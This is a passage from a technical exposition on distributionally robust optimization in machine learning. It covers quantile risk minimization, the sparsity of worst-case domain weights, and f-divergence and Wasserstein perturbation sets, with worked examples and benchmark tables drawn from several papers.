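The error ε₁ in the risk shrinks with more examples per domain, and the error ε₂ in the share of domains shrinks with more domains. If the estimated 95% quantile is 0.3, the model's risk is at most 0.3 + ε₁ in at least a fraction 0.95 − ε₂ of domains. The result holds for every model at once, including the one that training selects.

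A standard inequality used in the proof shows roughly how large ε₂ can be. For one model chosen in advance, with its risk known exactly in each of 243 domains, the error is at most 9 percentage points with 95% confidence, so a nominal 95% could actually be 86%. With three domains the margin is 78 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless. The full result needs an even wider margin because it has to hold for every model in the class.

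The guarantee holds however domains differ, but only if training and test domains are independent draws from the same Q. Eastwood and colleagues concede that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data with the assumption in mind. For example, one could choose 100 American hospitals at random, train on their data, and then use the model in all American hospitals.

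Dong and colleagues propose an objective with a weaker requirement. They minimise the average training risk while limiting the probability that the average risk on the test domains differs from it by more than a set amount. Training domains may then depend on one another, as long as they are independent of the test domains. But because the limit applies to an average over test domains, a model can satisfy it while performing very badly on one domain if it performs well on many others.

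### Experimental results

Eastwood and colleagues trained on 243 cameras from iWildCam and measured the risk at each of 48 others. The table gives the mean over the test data and several points in the distribution of risks across cameras. Lower values are better.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
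| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| QRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| QRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| QRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile gave the lowest risk at that quantile, and training for the 99% quantile did the same at 99%. Group DRO had a higher mean risk than ERM and did not reduce the risk on the worst camera. Its guarantee covers mixtures of the training cameras, but the test cameras were all new.

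The 99% quantile of 48 cameras depends on only the worst one or two, so those figures are fragile. QRM also beat ERM on the mean, which is surprising because the mean is much closer than the 99% quantile to what ERM minimises. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras may be harder than the training cameras. QRM may also have done better because each run started from a network already trained with ERM, and so had extra training.

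The trade-off was closer to what was expected on OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of molecules with 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains. ERM had the lowest mean risk, at 0.051, compared with 0.053 for QRM at α = 0.99. QRM reduced the risk in the worst domain from 16.04 to 7.16, but the domains contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst-domain figures may reflect a few unusual molecules. At the 99% quantile, QRM reduced the risk only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.46.

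Another experiment, ColoredMNIST, tests whether a model can ignore misleading colour when it classifies handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Red digits are low 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. The shape of the digit gives the right answer 75% of the time in all three domains. Colour predicts the answer better than shape even in the less favourable training domain, so training for the worst case over the two does not discourage a model from using colour. Group DRO scored 29.0% on the test domain and ERM 27.9%. QRM scored 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on digits without colour.

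That result depended on starting from an ERM-trained network. Starting from random parameters, QRM scored 53.4%. Eastwood and colleagues also chose the settings for every method by their performance on the test domain, and they set α so close to 1 that the objective amounted almost entirely to equalising the risks. A method from Krueger and colleagues that directly penalises the variance of the risks did equally well, at 71.6%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for equalising risks than for controlling a quantile.

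Five other image benchmarks have only four or six domains each, too few to measure quantiles, so Eastwood and colleagues reported average accuracy on held-out domains. QRM averaged 64.1%, ERM 63.3% and group DRO 60.9%. CORAL, which aligns the statistics of a network's internal features across domains, had the highest average in the comparison, 64.6%.

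## Why the solution is a sparse set of importance weights

Training for the worst case often leads to the same model as ordinary training on reweighted data. The weights can make examples from a few domains count for much more than usual and examples from other domains not count at all. The worked example with domains A and B, where every outcome is 0 in A and 1 in B, shows where these weights come from.

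### How the gradients balance

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on domain B if θ is below 0.5 and on domain A if θ is above 0.5. At the robust solution, θ = 0.5, the two domains have equal risk, so every split of the weight is equally good for the adversary.

At θ = 0.5, the derivative of A's risk, 2θ, is 1, and the derivative of B's risk, −2(1 − θ), is −1. These derivatives cancel when each domain has a weight of 0.5, so θ = 0.5 also minimises an ordinary weighted average, 0.5θ² + 0.5(1 − θ)².

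The same argument works for any number of domains and parameters, as long as the risks are differentiable. We call a domain active at a solution θ* if its risk there equals the maximum over all domains.

1. No direction can lead downhill for all the active domains at once. If one did, a small enough step along it would lower every active risk and keep the inactive risks below the old maximum, so the worst-case risk would fall.
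2. Treat the gradient of each active domain's risk as a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the number of parameters, and take the convex hull of these points. If the hull did not contain the origin, it would have a closest point u to the origin, and every gradient would have a positive inner product with u. A small step in the direction −u would then lower every active risk, which step 1 rules out. The hull therefore contains the origin.
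3. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the gradients. There are therefore non-negative weights q_e that sum to one and satisfy

Σ q_e ∇R_e(θ*) = 0,

where the sum runs over the active domains. Inactive domains have a weight of zero.

The left side is the gradient of the mixture's risk, Σ q_e R_e(θ), so θ* is a stationary point of that risk. If the risks are convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, so θ* is also a solution of ordinary training on the mixture. Sagawa and colleagues prove this for convex risks when the perturbation set and the set of allowed parameters are both convex and compact.

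Importance weights turn training on this mixture into weighted ERM. If domain e supplies a share p_e of the training data, each of its examples gets a weight of q_e/p_e. In the worked example, the weights are about 0.56 for A and 5 for B.

### Where the zeros come from

Suppose we add a domain C in which every outcome is 0.5, and it supplies half of the data, so that A's share falls to 45% and B's to 5%. The pooled answer rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The worst-case answer is still 0.5, where A and B still have equal risks of 0.25 and C has a risk of zero. The importance weights are about 1.1 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, so half of the data drops out of the weighted objective.

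Weighted training would return 0.5 even if C kept some weight, because C's own best prediction is 0.5. C's weight is zero because the adversary maximises the weighted average risk, and at θ = 0.5, moving weight from A or B to C would lower it. At a saddle point, all the weight is therefore on domains that tie for the highest risk.

For squared error, there is a direct way to find such weights. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, fix the distribution of inputs and let the outcomes for a given input differ between domains. If f_e(x) is the average outcome for input x in domain e, the robust predictor is a weighted average of these functions, Σ q_e f_e(x). This holds if the class of models is convex and contains every f_e. When all domains are equally noisy, the weights minimise

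E[(Σ q_e f_e(x))²] − Σ q_e E[f_e(x)²].

For A, B and C, the functions are the constants 0, 1 and 0.5, and the prediction is θ = q_B + 0.5q_C. The objective simplifies to θ² − θ + 0.25q_C. The expression θ² − θ is smallest at θ = 0.5, and 0.25q_C is smallest at q_C = 0, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The objective is minus the variance of the domains' average outcomes, so the adversary chooses the mixture with the largest variance. C's average is in the middle, so giving it weight would reduce the variance.

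Wang and colleagues give a geometric picture of a closely related objective. Each domain's best predictor is a point, and the robust predictor is the centre of the smallest circle that encloses them all. Points strictly inside the circle have no effect on it. In two dimensions, two or three points on the edge are always enough to determine the circle, however many lie inside.

Carathéodory's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Any point in the convex hull of a set of points in d-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. The gradients have d coordinates, so at most d + 1 domains need nonzero weight. For convex risks, a model with two parameters can therefore be a solution of weighted ERM on three cameras, whether the full dataset has ten cameras or 243.

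The proof removes domains one at a time until at most d + 1 have weight. If more than d + 1 domains have weight, there are numbers a_e, not all zero, that sum to zero and satisfy Σ a_e ∇R_e(θ*) = 0. Subtracting a multiple of each a_e from q_e leaves the total weight at one and the weighted gradient at zero. We increase the multiple until some weight reaches zero, drop that domain, and repeat.

The theorem guarantees that a sparse set of weights exists, but other sets may work too. Suppose B consists of two identical cameras, each with 5% of the data. The adversary can give each camera a weight of 0.25, or give one 0.5 and the other nothing. The importance weights are 5 and 5 in the first case, and 10 and 0 in the second.

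For neural networks, the bound is usually larger than the number of domains, so it doesn't guarantee any zero weights. For an image classifier with 25 million parameters, the theorem allows up to 25,000,001 weighted domains, more than any collection of camera traps has. Zero weights can then come only from inactive domains, and we can't predict from theory alone how many of those there will be.

Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, looked for this kind of sparsity in the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records of people's work and income. They divided it into ten groups by race and sex and trained a linear classifier on five features to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most six groups need weight when the model has five parameters. Near the solution, their algorithm drew data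 from only the two groups with the highest risks. More than 60% of all its draws came from the 186 women labelled "Amer-Indian-Eskimo" in the dataset, who make up 0.4% of the records.

These shares of draws only approximate the worst-case weights. The algorithm also relied on a small gap in risk, 1/512 on a loss scaled from 0 to 1, to separate the top groups from the rest. Some groups may therefore have narrowly missed getting any weight, and a slightly different sample could have produced a different list.

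### What survives without convexity

Słowik and Bottou prove that every local minimum of a DRO problem with finitely many domains is a stationary point, though not necessarily a minimum, of the risk on some mixture of those domains. Their proof, the closest-point argument above, does not require convex risks, so it covers neural networks with differentiable losses.

Their counterexample has one parameter w and two domains, whose risks are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny multiple of w² so that each has a minimum. These risks can be negative, but adding 1 to both would not affect the argument. The larger of the two is smallest at w = 0, where both are about 0.76. Their slopes there are 0.42 and −0.42, so they cancel under equal weights, as the theorem requires. But the average of the two risks is 0.76 at w = 0 and only about 0.12 at w = 2 or w = −2. The robust solution is a local maximum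 of the mixture's risk, and gradient descent on the mixture would move away from it.

Other weights don't help, because both curves bend downwards at w = 0 and so does every mixture of them. Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar case with two data points, in which the robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but Słowik and Bottou suspect that it is rare in large networks. If every domain's risk curves upwards at the solution, so does the risk of every mixture, and the stationary point is a local minimum. They cite evidence that training tends to follow paths where the loss curves upwards in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, though they concede that this doesn't settle the matter. They add that reweighting algorithms would not find the problematic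 solutions anyway. However, this also means that there could be a better robust model that these algorithms can't find.

#### The converse

A minimum of a mixture's risk is not always a DRO solution. The pooled answer of 0.1 minimises the risk on a mixture of A and B, for example, but its worst-case risk is 0.81. Słowik and Bottou's converse therefore needs offsets, which are numbers to subtract from each domain's risk before taking the maximum. If θ* is a local minimum of some mixture's risk, it is also a local minimum of

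max over e of [R_e(θ) − R_e(θ*)].

At θ*, every difference is zero. A nearby model with a lower maximum would have a lower risk in every domain, and therefore on the mixture. This is impossible because θ* is a local minimum of the mixture risk.

With offsets of 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, worst-case training does return 0.1. Any ordinary ERM solution is therefore also a worst-case solution under the right offsets. This converse helps explain what an algorithm has found, but it isn't evidence that the result is robust in any useful sense.

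#### Infinite perturbation sets

The first theorem can fail when the perturbation set is infinite, because the convex hull of infinitely many gradients may come arbitrarily close to the origin without containing it. Some mixtures then have gradients as close to zero as we like, but these mixtures may not converge to any distribution. Słowik and Bottou give the example of all normal distributions with a variance of 1. Mixing more and more of them, evenly spaced over an ever wider interval, approaches a uniform distribution over the whole number line, which does not exist.

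A condition called tightness prevents this. A set of distributions is tight if, for any ε > 0, a single bounded region contains at least 1 − ε of the probability under every distribution in the set. Any sequence of mixtures of these distributions then has a subsequence that converges to a probability distribution. If the gradient of the loss is also bounded and changes smoothly enough, θ* is a stationary point of the risk on that limit.

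Images satisfy tightness automatically because pixel values are bounded. Under the theorem's conditions, a classifier trained to withstand every alteration of its images that a person would not notice is a stationary point of ordinary training on some fixed distribution of images. That distribution depends on exactly which alterations count as unnoticeable, and Słowik and Bottou point out that nobody has a reliable measure of that. The fact that such alterations fool classifiers therefore can't be explained only by a failure to collect the right photographs.

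### The least favourable prior

Wald's "least favourable distribution" is another name for a set of worst-case weights. Statisticians usually call it the least favourable prior because it describes an unknown quantity before any data are observed.

A well-studied case is estimating a number μ from a single measurement Y = μ + Z, where the error Z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The goal is a low squared error, and μ is known only to lie between −m and m. Each possible value of μ corresponds to a domain, so there are infinitely many, and the estimator corresponds to the model.

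The solution can still be very sparse. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, showed that if the interval is no more than about two standard deviations wide, the worst case is a prior with half its weight on −m and half on m. *Comparisons of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean under SEL* gives the largest m for which this holds as about 1.057. For m = 1, the best estimator under this prior is tanh(Y). Its risk is about 0.45 if μ is 1 or −1, and about 0.39 if μ is 0. The values between −1 and 1 are inactive, like domain C.

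Carathéodory's theorem gives no useful bound here, because the estimator can be any function of Y and so has no fixed number of parameters. Dytso, Goldenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors*, cite a different reason for the sparsity, which Kempthorne proved in 1987. In problems like this one, the risk is an analytic function of μ, meaning that it has a power series around every point. Unless it is constant, such a function can reach its maximum at only finitely many points in a bounded interval. If Y can take only N values, an estimator of μ is a list of N numbers, so counting parameters can again give a bound. Dytso and colleagues prove that some least favourable prior then has at most a fixed multiple of N points. The multiple depends on the dimension of the unknown quantity and the number of constraints on its distribution.

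The number of points is finite but can be large. Casella and Strawderman found that somewhat wider intervals can require three points, and the number keeps growing as the interval widens. Barletta and Dytso (2026), in *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures*, prove that the number of points grows at least as fast as m√(log m), and that no point's weight exceeds a constant divided by m. For m = 100, their bounds imply at least 32 points, each with at most 4% of the weight. Bickel (1981), in *Minimax Estimation of the Mean of a Normal Distribution*, had already found that the smooth, single-peaked density cos²(πμ/2m)/m approximates the prior when m is large. A few large weights are therefore typical of narrow intervals, where the measurement error is large compared with the range of μ, but not of worst-case solutions in general.

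### Why nobody can look up the weights in advance

If the right weights were a property of the data, one could calculate them once, publish a rebalanced dataset, and train every later model on it with ERM. But they also depend on the perturbation set, the loss and the model. In the example with A and B, small changes to any of these have large effects:

- **The set.** Add a domain where every outcome is 2. The worst-case answer moves to 1, where A and the new domain tie. B now has a risk of zero, so the importance weight of its examples drops from 5 to 0.
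- **The loss.** Make predictions that are too low cost three times as much as before. The answer moves from 0.5 to 0.63, closer to B's outcome, but B's importance weight falls from 5 to 3.7. Errors in B now have a steeper gradient, so less weight is enough to balance it.
- **The model.** Give the model an input that reveals which domain an example comes from. It can then fit both domains perfectly, and any positive weights will do.

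Sagawa and colleagues therefore argue that reweighting is no easier than DRO, since finding the weights means solving a dual version of the same problem. They compared ERM and group DRO with a common shortcut, which weights each group by the inverse of its frequency so that all groups count equally. The comparison used three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, consists of pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation.

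The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal weights achieve most of the improvement on the two image datasets but none of it on MultiNLI. MultiNLI has six groups, and equal weights make each example in the smallest one count about 23 times as much as in ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasises the rare group at the expense of the others. A rare group may be easy to learn, and the worst-case weights would then not favour it much. The comparison isn't quite even, because the DRO runs could also use an extra term that favours small groups, but that term doesn't explain the MultiNLI result, since DRO also scored 77.7% there without it.

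Even the correct weights may not recover the robust model if, as with the squirrels, several models minimise the weighted risk. Weights of zero can cause this problem. Suppose a network can tell snow photographs from forest photographs, and its lowest possible risks are 0.3 in snow and 0.1 in forest. Snow then gets all the weight, so a model can minimise the weighted risk and still have a forest risk of 0.9.

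### The effective sample size

Large weights also make the weighted average noisier. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size. For examples with weights w_i, it is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

If the losses are independent and have equal variance, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of n_eff examples. Equal weights give n_eff = n. With 1,000 examples from the original two domains, 900 have a weight of 0.56 and 100 have a weight of 5. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so n_eff is 1,000,000/2,778 = 360, which is 64% lower than with equal weights.

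When several sets of worst-case weights exist, the sparsest may be a poor choice. If B consists of two identical cameras, splitting B's weight evenly between them keeps the effective sample size at 360. Putting all the weight on one camera reduces the effective sample size to about 189, because the other camera's photographs no longer contribute. If only three of 243 cameras with equally many photographs have nonzero weight, the effective sample size is at most 3/243 of the data, or about 1.2%.

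The Adult dataset is a more extreme case. If the group of 186 women had 60% of the weight, each of their records would count about 158 times as much as in ERM. The effective sample size would be at most 186/0.6², or about 517 of the 48,842 records, and a few unusual people among the 186 could noticeably change the classifier. The formula understates the value of the remaining data, because a learner needs examples from the inactive groups to find out that they are inactive, even though those examples have no weight in the final objective.

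## Perturbation sets around one training distribution

Many datasets have no domain labels. For example, a speech recogniser's training data may mix dozens of accents without recording which speaker has which. The learner can still train for the worst case by using a perturbation set of all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The result depends heavily on how the learner measures distance, because some measures allow reweighting the training examples and others allow altering them.

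### f-divergence balls

An f-divergence measures how uneven the importance weights have to be to turn one distribution into another. If w(z) = Q(z)/P(z) is the importance weight of example z, the f-divergence of Q from P is

D_f(Q, P) = E[f(w(z))], with z drawn from P,

where f is a convex function and f(1) = 0. If Q and P are the same, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. A ball of radius ρ around P contains every Q with a divergence of at most ρ.

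On a sample of n examples with losses ℓ_i, the adversary picks non-negative weights w_i that average 1 and satisfy (1/n) Σ f(w_i) ≤ ρ. The worst-case risk is the largest value of (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i that it can reach. Three choices of f are common:

- Chi-squared: f(w) = ½(w − 1)². Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles every radius.
- Kullback-Leibler (KL): f(w) = w ln w − w + 1.
- CVaR: f(w) = 0 for weights up to 1/α and infinity for larger ones, so the only limit is a cap on each weight.

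Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat CVaR as a limiting case of a family that also includes the other two.

Under all three, the adversary can only reweight examples that the training distribution could produce. Kuhn and colleagues point out that some other f-divergences allow new examples. One is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Its f grows only in proportion to w, so the divergence stays finite when a little probability moves to a new example.

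### Deriving the worst-case weights

Suppose the adversary moves a little weight from example j to example i. It gains in proportion to ℓ_i − ℓ_j and uses up its budget in proportion to f′(w_i) − f′(w_j), where f′ is the derivative of f. At the optimum, the gain per unit of budget must be the same for every pair of examples with positive weight. There are therefore two constants, η and τ, such that

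f′(w_i) = (ℓ_i − η)/τ.

The value of η makes the weights average 1, and τ makes them use the whole radius.

For chi-squared, f′(w) = w − 1, so each example's weight is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a threshold, and is zero if the loss is below the threshold. In a small ball, the threshold is below every loss, so all the weights are positive.

For KL, f′(w) = ln w, so the weight on example i is proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), where τ is called the temperature. An exponential is never zero, so every example keeps some weight.

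CVaR does not penalise weights up to the cap of 1/α, so the adversary gives the maximum weight to the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and zero to the rest. The result is the same average over the worst fraction as before, but applied to examples instead of domains.

### Five losses

Suppose a model has losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on five training examples. The table shows each example's share of the total weight, which is its importance weight divided by five.

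| Set | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Loss 10 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 6 |
| Chi-squared, threshold 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 8.27 |
| KL, temperature 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 7.20 |

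With a threshold of 2, the losses exceed the threshold by 0, 0, 1, 2 and 8. These add up to 11, so the shares are 0, 0, 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11. The worst-case risk is (3 + 8 + 80)/11 = 8.27, and the radius that produces this threshold is about 0.93. The first zero share appears once the radius exceeds 0.56.

Whether the weights are sparse therefore depends on the chosen set. CVaR always produces zeros here if α is at most 80%, chi-squared produces them only if the ball is large, and KL never does. A chi-squared ball of radius ρ contains exactly the weights whose effective sample size, n_eff, is at least n/(1 + 2ρ).

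In *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) fix the temperature instead of the radius. They connect the resulting weights to hard example mining, a family of methods that train a network more often on its high-loss examples. If every loss halves during training, the weights stay the same under a fixed radius but become more even under a fixed temperature.

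### Protecting subpopulations without labels

Duchi and Namkoong show that CVaR at level α equals the highest expected loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction α of the training distribution. If speakers with a certain accent supply 10% of the data, their expected loss cannot exceed the CVaR at 10%, even though nobody has labelled which speakers have the accent.

The chi-squared and KL balls also contain all these subpopulations if their radii are at least (1/α − 1)/2 and ln(1/α), respectively. For α = 40%, these minimum radii are 0.75 and 0.92, and they give worst-case risks of 7.86 and 8.76 on the five losses, compared with 7 for CVaR. These risks are higher because the balls also contain distributions that the modeller may not have meant to include, such as one with most of its weight on a single example.

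The CVaR bound can be loose, since the worst 10% of examples rarely all come from one group. It is more informative when the noise is similar everywhere. Duchi and Namkoong consider a mixture of normal distributions with different means and the same variance. As α approaches zero, the estimate that minimises CVaR moves from the overall mean to the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing all the group means, which is the estimate group DRO would give with group labels.

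### Wasserstein balls

No reweighting of forest photographs produces a photograph of snow. The Wasserstein distance allows the adversary to change the examples themselves. It needs a cost c(z, z′) for moving an example from z′ to z, such as the squared distance between them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, define the distance between two distributions as

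W_c(Q, P) = min E[c(Z, Z′)],

where Z follows Q, Z′ follows P, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. In other words, it is the lowest average cost of turning P into Q by moving probability. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution the adversary can reach with an average cost of at most ρ.

The importance-weight reading fails here, because the adversary can move a training image to a place where P has zero probability. A different formula takes its place:

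max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[ max over z of (ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀)) ] },

where z₀ is drawn from P. The adversary pays a price γ for each unit of moving cost and moves each example to wherever the loss minus the payment is highest. The minimum over γ finds the price at which the adversary just uses up its budget. The formula's main value, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) explains, is that it replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search for one number. If a worst-case distribution exists for N training examples, one of them needs at most N + 1 points, according to *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016).

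#### The worked example again

We can apply the formula to the pooled data from domains A and B, where 90% of outcomes are 0 and 10% are 1. Under squared-error loss, the model's prediction of θ = 0.1 has a risk of 0.09. Let the cost be the squared distance between the old and new outcomes, and let ρ = 0.01.

The best value of γ is 4, at which the adversary moves every outcome a third farther from the prediction. Outcomes of 0 move to −0.03 and outcomes of 1 move to 1.3, neither of which occurs in the training data. The average squared distance moved is 0.9 × 0.0011 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.01, which is the whole budget, and the risk rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

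In this example, a model with ordinary risk R has worst-case risk (√R + √ρ)². This increases with R, so the robust model is the ERM model, θ = 0.1, for every radius. The ball protects against errors in measuring the outcomes but, unlike group DRO, does not reduce the risk on domain B below that of the ERM model.

#### Regularisation and adversarial training

The robust model usually differs from the ERM model if the adversary can move the inputs. Moving an input a short distance can raise the loss by roughly that distance times the slope of the loss, so a gentler slope makes the model more robust. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao and Chen, 2017) shows that, for a broad class of losses, Wasserstein DRO approaches ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data.

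Suppose a linear model is trained with absolute error, the transport cost is plain distance, and inputs can move anywhere while outputs stay fixed. The worst-case risk then exactly equals the average loss plus ρ times the length of the coefficient vector. This second term penalises large coefficients, which is one of the oldest forms of regularisation in statistics.

Adversarial training, a related method for neural networks, alters each training image slightly to raise the loss and then trains on the altered image. The standard version limits the change to each image, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average change. The ball therefore allows large changes to a few images when the rest are left unchanged.

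Sinha and colleagues fix the price γ instead of the radius, which makes each training step a small change to ordinary training:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Adjust it to make the loss minus γ times the moving cost as large as possible.
3. Update the model with the gradient of the loss on the adjusted example.

The learner can set an infinite penalty for changing labels, so that only the images change. The method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Its guarantee requires a loss that changes smoothly with the input and a penalty large enough that the objective in step 2 has a single peak, so it covers only small to moderate changes. For networks with ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration is NP-hard. They recommend smooth units instead.

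### Moment sets

A moment set contains every distribution that satisfies certain conditions on its averages, such as a known mean and variance. Scarf's newsvendor problem used one, and some textbook inequalities are worst-case risks over such sets. Kuhn and colleagues give Chebyshev's inequality as an example. If only the mean and variance are known, the probability of being at least two standard deviations from the mean can be as high as 25%, compared with 4.6% for a normal distribution. The worst-case distribution puts three quarters of the probability on the mean and one eighth on each of the two points two standard deviations away.

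In practice the mean and variance are estimates too. Delage and Ye therefore allow a range of values for both, wide enough to include the true values with a chosen level of confidence. Conditions on higher moments would rule out more of the implausible distributions, but Kuhn and colleagues note that the resulting problems are generally NP-hard.

### Choosing the radius

The right radius depends on what the learner wants protection from. One concern is sampling error, which can lead ERM to pick a model that performs well only on the training sample. This error shrinks as the sample grows, so the radius can shrink too.

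#### A shrinking radius

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use a chi-squared ball of radius ρ/n. If no weight reaches zero, the worst-case risk is exactly

average loss + √(2ρ × variance of the losses / n).

The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Reweighting raises the average loss by the mean of (w_i − 1)(ℓ_i − average loss), which is at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the losses. The increase equals this product if the weights increase linearly with the losses. The ball limits the standard deviation of the weights to √(2ρ/n). For the five losses, the variance is 10, so a radius of 0.2 gives 4 + √(0.4 × 10) = 6, as in the table.

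The square root of variance/n is the standard error of the average loss, so the worst-case risk is the average loss plus a fixed number of standard errors. *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* (Namkoong and Duchi, 2016) shows that if this number is 1.64, the lowest worst-case risk of any model is an upper bound on the lowest possible true risk in about 95% of large samples.

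The worst-case objective is convex whenever the loss is, whereas penalising the variance directly generally gives a non-convex objective even when the loss is convex. Duchi and Namkoong also construct a problem in which minimising the worst-case objective gives an excess risk that falls at a rate of (log n)/n, compared with 1/√n for ERM.

A shrinking ball offers very little protection against a real change in the data. With 10,000 examples and 1.64 standard errors, an example whose loss is ten standard deviations above average gets only 1.16 times its usual weight.

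Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, derive a radius from a different requirement. The probability that the true expected loss exceeds the predicted loss must fall roughly as exp(−rn), where the learner chooses the rate r. For data with finitely many possible values, they prove that the least cautious prediction meeting this requirement is the worst case over a KL ball of radius r. Their ball measures the divergence of the observed data from each candidate distribution, the reverse of the KL ball above. Keeping r constant is demanding, because the probability must keep falling exponentially as n grows. If the learner only wants to keep it near 5%, r can be about 3/n, and the radius again shrinks as n grows.

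#### A fixed radius

The other concern is that future data will follow a different distribution. More training data do not make this less likely, so the radius should stay fixed as the sample grows. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) study this case. With a fixed radius, the worst-case guarantee covers every distribution within ρ of the true training distribution, but the learner must estimate the worst case from a sample.

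The amount of data this estimation needs depends on how fast f grows. If f grows like w^k for large weights w, a smaller k penalises large weights less and makes the ball bigger. For bounded losses, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the excess worst-case risk of the learned model shrinks like 1/√n if k is at least 2, which includes chi-squared, and like n^(−(k−1)/k) if k is between 1 and 2. Halving the excess risk therefore takes about 4 times as much data at k = 2, 8 times as much at k = 1.5, and 32 times as much at k = 1.25.

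Duchi and Namkoong prove that no other method can achieve better rates in general. Their hard cases have losses that are almost always zero but occasionally large. These rare losses have a big effect on the worst case, but a sample may contain none of them.

The theory doesn't determine which ρ to use. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of f and ρ an open question and suggest two rules of thumb. One is to split the data into five equal groups by outcome value and pick the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to choose the settings using a small extra dataset from a subpopulation known to be harder than average. In a simulation, 100 such examples were enough to pick settings that also worked well on a rarer and more extreme group. Both rules reintroduce some group information, but only for choosing settings.

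### When a divergence ball changes nothing

A fixed f-divergence ball has a weakness in classification. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that under the 0-or-1 loss, worst-case risk over the ball ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, except that all classifiers whose worst-case risk has reached 1 tie.

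The argument relies on there being only two possible losses:

1. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a fraction p of the data. The adversary can give all the misclassified examples the same weight, r₁, and all the others the same weight, r₀. If it had an optimal solution with unequal weights, averaging them within each set would leave the risk unchanged and, because f is convex, would not increase the divergence.
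2. The worst-case risk is then p × r₁. The limits on r₁ depend only on p, f and the radius, so two classifiers with the same error have the same worst-case risk, whichever examples they get wrong.
3. A larger p gives a larger worst-case risk until it reaches 1. At that point, all the weight is on errors and the risk can't rise further.

CVaR is the simplest case. The worst fraction α of examples includes as many errors as possible, so a model with error rate p has a worst-case risk of p/α, or 1 if p is larger than α. For a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, the worst-case risk is p + √(2ρp(1 − p)) for p up to 1/(1 + 2ρ), and 1 for larger p.

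Suppose that 10% of the data come from a minority group. Classifier X is wrong on 8% of both the minority and the majority. Classifier Y is wrong on 70% of the minority and never on the majority, so its overall error is 7%. Under CVaR at 20%, Y is the robust choice because its worst-case risk is 35%, compared with 40% for X. Under CVaR at 5%, the two tie because both have a worst-case risk of 100%. Under group DRO, X is the robust choice because its risk in the worst group is 8%, compared with 70% for Y.

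#### Training with a smooth loss

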